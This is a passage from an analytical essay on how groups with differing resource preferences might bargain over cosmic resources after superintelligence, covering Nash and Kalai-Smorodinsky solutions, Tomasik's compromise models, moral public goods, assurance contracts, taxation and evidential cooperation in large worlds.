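After the arrival of superintelligence, the people who decide how society develops may be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. Most self-interested preferences have quickly diminishing returns, as in the quasilinear example, so people could end up spending nearly everything on a preference that is weak but has no diminishing returns. Forethought takes this as some reason to expect people to spend a larger share of resources altruistically, but not as a strong reason to expect them to spend most resources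 that way, since the preferences with the slowest diminishing returns may be selfish. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or ever more shrines to their own image. In his forum summary, Will MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies like stamps.

Some people might also want more than their rivals have, such as a larger collection of galaxy-sized works of art. These preferences leave less room for trade than a desire for many copies of oneself, because two rivals cannot both have the larger collection. People who want copies may still be able to trade if they differ over where or when to run them.

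Forethought looks for evidence in the behaviour of the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that yield. The giving figure is an indirect estimate, based on the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth, so a proportional share would be $40 to 50 billion. Forethought adds that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and that giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

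These numbers are evidence against the hope that wealth by itself makes people altruistic, but they are weaker evidence about whether people's wants run out. A billionaire who reinvests nearly everything may plan to give it away later, may value control of a company for its own sake, or may have no wants left to spend it on, so that the money keeps growing anyway. People today also cannot buy the goods they might value linearly in the future, such as copies of themselves.

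Another model fits present behaviour about as well, in which people seem to devote a roughly fixed share of their resources to moral causes. Forethought observes that people very rarely give much more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. If that habit lasts, people who become a thousand times richer will spend a thousand times as much on themselves, so their private wants will never level off. Forethought derives this pattern by modelling a person as a selfish part and an altruistic part that bargain over the budget. The shares stay fixed only if the two parts have value functions of the same form. If the altruistic part's function is linear and the selfish part's is logarithmic, the altruistic share rises with wealth.

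Resource-hungry preferences might also spread without anyone changing their mind. Patient people save more, and impartial altruists have a reason to be patient, since saved wealth can help more people later. Over a long enough period, they could come to own most resources. People with linear preferences are also more willing to take risks that pay off on average, such as buying doubtful claims to distant galaxies. If different groups take separate risks, the risk-takers will probably end up richer overall, but they could all lose if they make the same bet, for instance that no aliens have settled a large region of space.

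Forethought doubts that this process would favour the correct view. Extremely patient people can be wholly selfish or committed to a mistaken ideology, and it might even be right to discount the future. If people soon make the main decisions about space, and those decisions last, differences in saving will not have time to matter. Trade could work much faster, because an impatient group might sell its future claims all at once.

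None of this evidence is strong, but it points more towards resource-hungry preferences than satiable ones. A person becomes resource-hungry if even one of their wants can never be fully satisfied, including any they acquire after long reflection with superintelligent advisers. With enough wealth, that want will dominate the rest.

### Whether the correct view is resource-hungry

Common sense favours satiable moral views. A linear view can seem fanatical because it implies that a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future if the other galaxies were not put to extremely good use. The common-sense utopia is smaller still, so the gamble is more than 200,000 times as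 valuable. Many people would see this as a reason to think that value has an upper limit.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views become linear in practice. The universe is probably much larger than the part anyone can observe, and may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity adds only a tiny amount to an enormous total, and a smooth concave curve is almost straight over a tiny range. Using √*r* again, if nothing of value exists elsewhere, the first 50 units that humanity adds are worth 7.07 and the next 50 only 2.93. But if a million units exist elsewhere, the second 50 are worth 99.997 per cent as much as the first.

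A view can escape this reasoning if it applies the limit only to the difference that humanity makes, and if the limit is low enough for humanity to come close to it. But such views have a serious flaw: they violate stochastic dominance. They can rank one option below another even when the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness in the universe.

Forethought offers another argument for linearity, drawing on work by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. It seems odd that the value of helping people here would depend on how many people live happily in a distant galaxy, or lived happily in the distant past. A view is called separable if this value does not depend on such distant lives. Among theories of population ethics that satisfy some standard technical conditions, only those on which value is linear in the number of people, at a given level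 of well-being, are separable in space and time. People who think variety matters, as MacAskill proposes in *The Saturation View*, have a reason to give up separability, because the value of one more life then depends on how many similar lives exist elsewhere.

Both arguments concern how good outcomes are, so neither implies that selfish wants are linear. A person who wants one beautiful planet to live on will not want a second just because the universe turns out to be large. But if the arguments are persuasive, the correct moral view is more likely to be resource-hungry, and so are the rival views of every other group that cares impartially about the whole universe. A minority with a resource-hungry view might therefore get better terms from selfish people with modest wants than from idealists who disagree with it.

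One might concentrate on the possibility that the correct view is satiable, since a very good future would then be easy to achieve. Carl Shulman made a related point in a comment on *No Easy Eutopia*: if the future's value is the product of a great many factors, people who improve one factor will still get many others wrong. They might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. Their efforts would do far more good in worlds where better bargaining, knowledge and wealth lead people to get things right systematically.

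MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors: the point holds for a hundred but perhaps not for five. He agreed that worlds in which people converge on the correct view matter more, but he would not extend this to worlds where most value is easy to secure because value has a low limit. Satiable and linear views can both be scaled so that the best feasible future is 1 and extinction is 0, but that choice of scale is arbitrary, and the gap between the two outcomes may matter much more on a linear view. Satiable views therefore don't deserve most of the attention just because a larger fraction of their value is easy to secure.

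Satiable views still have a good claim to a small share of resources. Very few resources would be enough to secure a near-best future by the standards of many of these views, so Forethought recommends setting aside a small fraction of all resources for this purpose.

### Competition from other resource-hungry groups

In the galaxy example, the minority was the only buyer of far galaxies. If other groups also have linear preferences, they will want to buy the same galaxies from the satiable majority. How much the minority can get then depends on its share of power among resource-hungry groups, which may differ greatly from its share of all power.

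Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, they will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences. If all the altruists have linear preferences, about a tenth of the whole population has linear preferences of some kind. The guess is a compromise between two opposing considerations. Very few people today care about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But wealth and reflection may give many others linear preferences before the bargaining begins.

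In the galaxy example, the minority gains much less from trade if other groups also have resource-hungry preferences. Suppose the minority again owns 1 per cent of every galaxy, other resource-hungry groups own 9 per cent, and the satiable majority owns 90 per cent. The minority and the other resource-hungry groups sell their shares of the near galaxy to the majority, which gives them its 900 far galaxies in return. If they divide these in proportion to what they sold, the minority receives 90 and ends up with 100 of the 1,001 galaxies. Trade has raised it from 1 per cent of achievable value to 10 per cent, compared with the 99.9 per cent it could have reached without competitors. The other 900 far galaxies belong to groups that want them as much as the minority does, so further trade with those groups would require a hybrid good or some difference in what they want.

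By the same arithmetic, a minority would have to start with about 5 per cent of all power to reach half of achievable value. If half of the population had linear preferences, instead of a tenth, the minority would need 25 per cent. The guess also counts all altruists together, although they disagree widely about what is best. Forethought notes that its optimism here requires many of them to converge on the correct view after reflection. If only one in ten does, those with the correct view would end up with about 5 per cent of achievable value, even if 1 person in 20 is an altruist.

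## What decides the minority's share in a bargain

Even without competitors, a minority can't count on getting the best terms its partner would accept. In the example of one near galaxy and 1,000 far ones, an exchange that benefits both sides could leave the minority with anything from 1 to 99.9 per cent of achievable value. Economists use bargaining theory to try to work out where in such a range two parties will settle.

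### The range of acceptable deals

Each possible deal gives each party a utility, a number that measures how fully the party gets what it wants. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the two can reach together, including those they can reach only by a lottery between deals. One of these pairs is the disagreement point, and neither party will accept a deal that gives it less than it gets there. Among the remaining deals, rational parties will choose one on the outer edge of the set, where neither can gain unless the other loses.

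The disagreement point is what each side gets if talks fail, so law and force matter as much as preferences. In the galaxy example, each side would keep what it owns. If the majority could confiscate the minority's hundredth of the near galaxy, the minority would have nothing to sell. If failed talks led to a war for everything, each side's disagreement point would depend on its chance of winning.

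### Two ways to pick one deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the best-known answer. He considered two highly rational people who know each other's preferences, have equal bargaining skill and cannot affect each other's welfare without consent. (Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.) He then laid down conditions, or axioms, for a reasonable solution:

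- No other feasible deal is better for both parties.
- If the situation is symmetrical, both gain equally.
- The units in which each party's utility is measured make no difference.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities from the deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, and no other swap available to them gives a larger product. This doesn't necessarily mean Bill did better, because the theory doesn't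 treat one unit of his utility as equal to one of Jack's.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of axioms. Each party's maximum is the most it could gain from a deal that the other would still accept. Under the rule, the parties choose the efficient deal that gives each the same fraction of its own maximum.

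In the galaxy example, the Nash solution gives the minority all 990 of the majority's far galaxies and 99.9 per cent of achievable value. Giving up another far galaxy reduces the majority's gain by such a small fraction that the product of the two sides' gains keeps rising until the majority has none left to give. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the minority about 901 far galaxies and 91 per cent of achievable value, because it also depends on the most each side could have gained, and the majority's best possible deal involved giving up almost nothing.

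Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule breaks Nash's fourth axiom. Suppose a treaty forbade any deal for fewer than 800 far galaxies. Neither rule would have picked such a deal, and the Nash solution would stay at 990. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would rise from 901 to about 972, because the treaty would reduce the largest gain the majority could hope for.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity. If new possibilities let one party get more at every level of the other's satisfaction, that party should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose each side could get at most 100 and the Nash solution gives each 75. A new technology then lets the second side get 77.5 when the first gets 75, and 70 instead of nothing when the first gets 100. The Nash solution moves to 100 for the first side and 70 for the second, so the second side loses 5 points even though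 its options have improved. A minority could lose this way as technology opens up new deals. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no solution that meets the other standard requirements can satisfy both independence and monotonicity.

The two rules often give the same result. If the majority values the far galaxies at 0.1 in total instead of 0.001, it will give at most 100 of them for the minority's piece of the near one. Under both rules, it then gives about 50, and the minority reaches 6 per cent of achievable value. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, explains that the two rules agree if both sides value some resource linearly and can transfer it to each other. They differed in the original example because the majority ran out of far galaxies to trade.

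The bargaining procedure also affects the minority's share. In *Compromise by “multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) describe a procedure in which two parties take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. They prove that rational players will reach an efficient compromise based on putting both sides' preferences on a common scale. A minority with some influence over how the bargaining is organised could therefore gain or lose before anyone makes an offer.

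### Patience

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the haggling itself, which Nash's theory and Kalai and Smorodinsky's leave out. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each round of delay multiplies the pie's value by a fraction, *d*₁ for the player who makes the first offer and *d*₂ for the other. If both are rational, the first player gets (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂) of the pie. Suppose a minority that loses 0.1 per cent a year from waiting bargains with a majority that loses 3 per cent, with one offer a year. The minority gets about 97 per cent of the pie, whichever side goes first. The majority accepts because it would lose more by waiting for a better offer than it could gain. The pie includes only what neither side can enjoy without an agreement, so the minority gets about 97 per cent of the gains from a deal, not of all resources.

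Rubinstein's formula assumes that nothing happens between offers except delay. In the model in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), players can still affect each other's payoffs while they disagree. If they are patient enough, many outcomes are possible, including long and wasteful delays, even when everyone is fully rational. Groups that share a civilisation would keep affecting each other during negotiations, so patience may help the minority less reliably than Rubinstein's formula suggests.

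### Dividing what rivals could fight over

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which will let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering even if most habitats disappear. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each expects 50 from the race. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might then get a guaranteed 60.

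Tomasik argues that each side's share of a compromise should depend on its chance of winning, which may be roughly proportional to its resources and potential for growth. In one of his examples, ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning against welfarists. On the curve he assumes for what the two sides can achieve together, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88, so both do better than their chances alone would give them.

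The welfarists gain in this example because the ecologists care about some animals much more than others. A minority can also gain from differences in attitudes to risk, even when both sides want identical resources. Suppose a majority would win a fight for everything with probability 0.9, and fighting destroys nothing. If the majority's utility is the square root of its share, a fight gives it an expected utility of 0.9. A guaranteed share *s* gives it √*s*, so it prefers any guaranteed share above 81 per cent to a fight. A minority with linear utility wants at least the 10 per cent it would expect from fighting, so the two can agree on any share for the minority between 10 and 19 per cent.

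The Nash solution is the minority's share *m* that maximises (*m* − 0.1)(√(1 − *m*) − 0.9). This share is about 14.5 per cent, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is almost the same. The table gives the Nash solution for other combinations, with the odds still at 0.9 to 0.1.

| Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Minority shares that both accept | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| share | share | 10% only | 10% |
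| √share | share | 10–19% | 14.5% |
| share to the power 0.1 | share | 10–65% | 41% |
| √share | √share | 1–19% | 8.4% |
| share | √share | 1–10% | 4.8% |

If both sides value resources linearly, a guaranteed tenth is worth as much to the minority as a one-in-ten chance of everything, so neither side gains from a deal that only divides the resources. They may still gain by trading different kinds of resource, or by avoiding a destructive fight. If a fight would destroy a fifth of all resources, the majority would expect 72 per cent from fighting and the minority 8 per cent. The Nash solution splits the 20 per cent they save equally, which gives the minority 18 per cent. A tiny minority could not expect the same gain, because it could hardly make a war so destructive.

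Some parties would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a guaranteed share. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. That person prefers an even chance of all matter to a guaranteed half, because half would be worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A majority with such preferences and a 90 per cent chance of winning would demand about 95 per cent. A minority that values resources linearly would refuse the remaining 5 per cent, since it would have a 10 per cent chance of winning everything. Tomasik thinks preferences like the majority's are rare.

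A very satiable majority could concede almost everything. Suppose its utility is *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the number of galaxies it holds out of 20 billion, and the minority has a one-in-a-million chance of winning them all in a fight. The majority would then rather accept any guaranteed number of galaxies above about a million than fight. The Nash solution gives the majority about 141 million galaxies, or 0.7 per cent of the total, and the minority the other 99.3 per cent. When each side kept what it owned, a minority with one part in a million could reach only 0.1 per cent. The minority can get more when the alternative is a fight for everything, because it can then offer even a satiated majority safety from total defeat.

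This result is the most encouraging for a small minority and the least likely to hold in practice. A group with a millionth of all resources may have no chance of winning a war. Even if it had one, the majority could use a few galaxies to build better defences instead of giving up nearly 20 billion. If many other groups posed the same danger, each would want a share. Offering not to attack in return for resources is also close to extortion.

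### When the minority is the one that concedes

Partners who are easily satisfied, risk-averse or impatient concede more, and so does the minority if it has these traits. With square-root utility, the minority in the table gets 8.4 per cent of resources, less than its 10 per cent chance of winning a fight, even when the majority is equally cautious. If value on the correct view is proportional to resources, the minority should reject that deal, because a certain 8.4 per cent of achievable value is worse than a one-in-ten chance of all of it. But if value on the correct view rises with the square root of resources, the same share secures 29 per cent of achievable value, and the minority does better than it would by fighting.

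In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, Rausser and Simon (2016) show that caution weakens a party's bargaining position when it applies to gambles that might end in breakdown or something about as bad. A party can be more cautious than another about all other gambles and still be the tougher bargainer. Economists had long accepted only the broader result that a party more averse to every risk gets worse terms, under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A minority could therefore be very careful in choosing between good futures without getting worse terms, as long as it was no more afraid of failed talks than its partners were.

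Risk aversion can even help a party if the deal is a gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than having no agreement. The more cautious that party is, the better the terms it gets. For example, a cautious minority might give up a safe galaxy only for doubtful claims to many distant ones.

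A minority does not get better terms under either solution just because the outcome matters more to it. Both solutions ignore the units of utility, so multiplying all the minority's utilities by a thousand does not change the result. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts these with other solutions, such as the utilitarian one, that treat utilities as real quantities. Under those rules, caring more can count in a party's favour, but a self-interested majority would have little reason to adopt them.

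Caring about what other people do can reduce the minority's share of resources. Tomasik describes one group that wants only paperclips and has twice the power of another that wants only staples, so they would normally divide resources two to one. If the staple-makers could fit paperclips inside their staples, they could offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Suppose each unit of resources spent on these staples gives the paperclip group half as much as a unit spent on paperclips. The Nash solution then gives the staple-makers half of all resources, while the paperclip group still rises from 67 to 75 per cent of what it wants. A minority that cares about how the majority treats digital minds is in a similar position to the paperclip group, because the majority can demand resources in return for treating those minds decently, and the minority may be right to agree.

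Having more to lose weakens the majority's bargaining position. In a model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness makes breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share loses more from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes the division towards equality. But this works only if the majority would lose a lot from a breakdown, and a majority that expects to win nine fights in ten would lose much less.

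### When to bargain

The previous section's quasilinear spender, who tires of food, shelter and comforts but not of simulated copies of herself, would give up a much larger share of her wealth for security when she is poor. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of keeping everything in a fight and otherwise loses it all. With $400, all of which she spends on food, shelter and comforts, she would give up as much as 19 per cent to avoid the fight. With $1 million, she would give up only 10.004 per cent. A linear minority demands 10 per cent in either case, so the gain from a deal, as a share of her wealth, almost disappears when she is rich. As before, this assumes that she does not look ahead to the copies she will one day be able to afford.

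A second reason to bargain early is that people don't yet know who will win. A majority with a 90 per cent chance of victory and square-root utility would give up as much as 19 per cent of the total to avoid the risk of losing. Once it has won, that risk is gone and it has no such reason to give up anything. Bargaining early therefore achieves little unless something binds the winner to the agreement, because the winner would prefer to break it once the result is known.

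Distance gives a third reason. Tomasik calculates that a message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, a region of galaxies 110 million light years across, would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and the decision would take another 55 million to return. Ignoring the expansion of space, there might be time for about 10,000 rounds in a trillion years, but it would be very hard to check that those living in distant galaxies were keeping their promises. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. The groups could take separate regions, or send out probes that carry the same compromise. He adds that minds that go on learning for billions of years may not keep the values on which the compromise rests.

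A group can also settle too early. Tomasik compares a growing moral movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. He thinks the movement to reduce wild animals' suffering is small now but could grow greatly, so he would not accept a poor compromise on its behalf today. But waiting is risky. Google offered $5.75 billion for the online company Groupon in 2010, Groupon refused, and by 2012 it was worth less than that. If everyone had the same forecast of the movement's growth, its partners would already offer terms that reflected its future strength, and it would gain nothing on average by waiting. Waiting makes sense if the movement has good reason to expect more growth than its partners do.

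### Whether such bargains have moral authority

In all these models the weaker side usually gets less, and people disagree about whether this matters morally. Nash wrote of deals that two people "might agree upon as fair bargains", although he was solving for the amount of satisfaction each should expect. Some philosophers try to derive morality from the terms that rational, self-interested people would accept. On such a theory, a bargain weighted by power could have moral authority, because everyone consents to it and is better off than without it.

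The obvious objection is that those without power are protected only if someone powerful cares about them. The wild animals in Tomasik's example are not parties to the deal, and they benefit only because the welfarists have a chance of winning. Tomasik treats weighting by power as a fact about compromise, not an ideal. He concedes that it amounts to "might makes right" and conflicts with common beliefs about fairness and democracy, but he sees no way around it.

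Tomasik imagines a farmer who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves. He says a compromise with this farmer would still be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because slavery's opponents have so much more power. By the same reasoning, a compromise in a society where slaveholders held 99 per cent of the power would mostly favour slavery, but almost nobody would think that this made slavery any less wrong. If the value of a future doesn't depend on who holds power, a bargain between the powerful has little moral authority and is at most the best result the minority can get.

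## Paying together for what many people value a little

Groups with linear preferences that want the same galaxies gain little from the bargains described so far, unless they find an almost perfect hybrid good. In February 2026, Forethought proposed another way for them to gain. Suppose people mainly want things for themselves, but all care slightly about the same other thing. Everyone might be better off if they all paid for it together, even though nobody would pay for it alone.

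In economics, a public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air. A moral public good is something many people value for moral reasons whoever pays for it, such as an end to poverty or to factory farming, though they may gain nothing from it personally. Forethought expects such goods to matter especially in distant galaxies, because the people who decide how to use those galaxies will probably never visit them.

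### Origins in the economics of charity

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) observed that someone distressed by other people's poverty benefits equally from its relief no matter who pays. Many people might therefore give only if everyone else did. Public pressure can persuade them to give in a small community, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal one. Although Friedman was a leading advocate of free markets, he accepted this as a reason for governments to relieve poverty.

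Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, modeled the same idea. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff's income rises. Mutt can then benefit both of them by giving Jeff money, until he values another dollar for himself as much as another dollar for Jeff. If Mutt cares too little about Jeff, no transfer benefits both. With only two people, Mutt would probably give voluntarily. With many people, each donor is tempted to leave the giving to others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this may be the basic reason for having a government.

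The AI researcher Paul Christiano named such goods in *Moral public goods* (2020), where he imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving away a dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar he loses. Every noble would therefore refuse to give alone but would vote for the tax.

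### A thousandfold gain

Forethought applies this reasoning to a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, or with a good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Their preferences are all linear. Each values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and values other people's copies at almost nothing.

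Suppose each owner values a galaxy of their own copies at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001. Nobody will switch to the shared good on their own. But if all million owners switch, each gets a million galaxies worth 0.001 each, for a total of 1,000. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own values, without having become less selfish. Not everyone needs to join, since any group of more than 1,000 owners would gain by switching together.

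The gains are much larger than two equal partners could get from a hybrid good, because there are many more participants and they need to find only one thing that they all value a little, rather than a use of resources that is nearly ideal by a million different standards.

### Ten billion spenders

Forethought's second model adds ordinary needs. It extends the quasilinear preferences described earlier, with *x* dollars spent on food, shelter and comforts ("basics") and *y* on copies. The new term, *g*, is everybody's total spending on the shared good. A person's utility is

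*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

Total wealth is $100 trillion. The table shows how it is spent when one ruler owns everything and when 10 billion people own $10,000 each.

| | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | all the rest | $0 |
| 10 billion owners acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

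These results come from comparing what one more dollar is worth in each use. As before, once a person has spent $400 on basics, another dollar is worth more if spent on copies. A dollar spent on the shared good is worth only 5 × 10⁻¹². The ruler and each separate owner therefore spend everything above $400 on copies.

When the owners act together, each dollar that a person contributes comes with a dollar from each of the others, so it buys $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar spent on copies, so nobody buys copies any more. A dollar spent on basics is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls below 0.05 once *x* passes 100, so each person spends $100 on basics and the remaining $9,900 on the shared good.

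Acting together raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. The gain is much smaller than in the first example because there are only twice as many people as the agreement needs. Each person values copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so with 4 billion people the shared good would get nothing. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. It therefore favours spreading power among many people, provided they can coordinate.

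### Why voluntary agreements may fail

In the second model, someone who spent all $10,000 on themselves while everyone else paid would have a utility of about 755, because they would lose almost none of the shared good. Everyone has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, each person's utility falls back to 260. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A harbour can charge ships that benefit from its lighthouse, but nobody can charge people for knowing that poverty has ended. Like Friedman, Forethought doubts that social pressure would work in large groups.

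People may also hold back because they fear that others will not pay. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a talk on ways to pay for public goods, distinguishes this assurance problem from free-riding. An assurance contract solves the assurance problem by taking money only if enough people sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal cancels the deal, and someone might refuse irrationally or because the organisers misjudged what that person wants.

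Forethought also modelled a contract that takes effect if 90 per cent of people sign, with each signer then paying a dollar. Suppose 1,000 people each value spending on the shared good 1 per cent as much as spending on copies of themselves. If 900 people sign, the contract raises $900, which is worth $9 to each of the 1,000. A person whose signature is decisive gains $8 by signing, while a person whose signature is unnecessary wastes a dollar. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

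Much larger gains can make success likely. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much as copies, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. But if they value it only 0.001 per cent as much, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, even though success would give each of them $900 of value for a dollar.

The organisers could draw lots to choose 900 of the 1,000 people and require all 900 to sign. Each of them would then know that the deal depended on their signature, but a single refusal would again ruin it. A dominant assurance contract makes signing less risky by paying signers a small sum if the contract fails, but people can still hope that it will succeed without them. Forethought also considers quadratic funding, in which a fund matches people's donations, but someone has to provide the matching money. It cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that, for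 some kinds of single-round scheme, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that everyone will contribute. Schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid in earlier rounds, may do better, but Forethought has studied them less.

Advanced technology might make contracts harder to break, but it might also create new ways to free-ride. Someone who expected others to propose a deal to fund a shared good could alter their own mind to stop caring about that good. The organisers would then leave them out, and the others would pay for something this person had originally wanted. If everyone did this, there would be no deal. The organisers could announce in advance that they would ask everyone who had ever cared about the good to pay. But people might alter themselves before the announcement, so each side would race to commit first.

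### The case for taxation

A government can avoid these problems by making everyone pay. Forethought prefers an arrangement in which many people share power and a government taxes them to fund the shared goods they vote for.

The government still has to find out how much people value a good, and people have a reason to understate this if their answers affect their taxes. Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, designed a tax scheme under which people do best by revealing their true preferences. The scheme addresses dishonest answers but not refusals to take part, because it assumes the government can already collect taxes.

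Small taxes may also achieve nothing if people already give. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr 1982) argues that donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government transfers, until private giving reaches zero. Nobody gives voluntarily in Forethought's second model, so a tax would displace nothing there. In a real society with many donors, a tax might have to be large to make a difference.

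Taxation also lacks the most attractive feature of trade, that everyone gains. Pasour (1981), in *Pareto optimality as a guide to income redistribution*, objects that someone who judges policies by whether they benefit everyone can say nothing about a policy that harms some people. A tax harms anyone who does not value what it pays for. Friedman saw a danger that a majority might tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and could suggest no remedy except the voters' self-restraint. Forethought accepts that even in a democracy a minority may pay for goods it does not value while the goods it prefers go unfunded. It still thinks taxation is currently the best option, because the problems with voluntary contracts may be unsolvable.

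### Cooperation with distant minds

Forethought also considers a way to fund shared goods without contracts or governments, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). ECL is the idea that people have a reason to cooperate with distant agents they can never meet, because their own choices are evidence about what those agents will choose. Suppose Anna owns a galaxy and must decide how to spend a dollar. The reasoning has five steps.

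1. The universe, or a larger multiverse, probably contains huge numbers of agents whom Anna can never affect. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as she does.
2. If she spends the dollar on copies of herself, this is evidence that those agents also spend theirs on copies of themselves.
3. Their copies are worthless to her, unless the agents are exact duplicates of Anna.
4. If she spends the dollar on the shared good, this is evidence that they do so too, and she values what they create.
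5. She should therefore choose the shared good if there are enough such agents to make up for how much less she values it.

The relevant ratio is the number of agents who value the shared good divided by the number who share Anna's private values, counting only agents whose choices correlate with hers. If she values copies of herself a billion times as much as the shared good, this ratio must exceed a billion for her to favour the shared good. Agents count in proportion to the strength of the correlation, so a trillion agents with a correlation of 1 per cent count as 10 billion. Forethought thinks the ratio could exceed 10³⁰.

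ECL would remove the incentive to free-ride, because Anna cannot expect her counterparts to contribute if she does not. It would also give a dictator the same reason as anyone else to fund the shared good. ECL would affect our own civilisation's future only by changing how people here spend their resources, although they would make that change because of what they expect to happen elsewhere.

Step 5 relies on evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act that gives them the best expectations about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. In a standard example, a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, evidential decision theorists cooperate because the copy will almost certainly do the same, while causal decision theorists cheat because their choice does not affect the copy's. Causal decision theorists would tell Anna to buy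 copies of herself, since her dollar changes nothing in places she cannot reach. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and ECL will not lead people to fund shared goods unless they accept evidential decision theory or something like it.

Even someone who accepts it may doubt that the ratio is large, and Forethought's authors disagree about this. If the agents who think like Anna also tend to share her private values, those values have many supporters elsewhere, and switching to the shared good gains her much less.

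*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk blog post that uses an older name for ECL, discusses further difficulties and describes itself as highly speculative. Agents in different civilisations differ in knowledge, resources and goals, so it is unclear whether they face similar enough decisions. People may also think they are following a rule that benefits everyone when it really favours themselves. Someone with popular values might decide to support whatever benefits the most value systems, without noticing that this gives people with rare values nothing. If distant agents are equally careless, cooperation produces smaller gains than each expects. A minority with an unusual correct view could then spend its resources on other people's projects and get nothing back.

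### Other preferences and other coalitions

Forethought tested whether its conclusion depends on linear preferences. If people spend a fixed share of their resources on moral causes whatever the price, as many seem to do today, coordination makes no difference. People who always spend 5 per cent on the shared good will do so whether they act separately or together, and so will a dictator with the same habit.

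Coordination does help if both private and shared goods have smoothly diminishing returns. Suppose each of 1,000 people has the utility function √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is their spending on private goods and *g* is total spending on the shared good. By Forethought's formulas, a dictator would spend about 1 per cent of all resources on the shared good, owners acting separately about 0.001 per cent, and owners who coordinate about 91 per cent. Spreading power without coordination leads to the least spending on the shared good because one person's private wants become less pressing as they get richer, while a thousand poorer people each have their own to satisfy.

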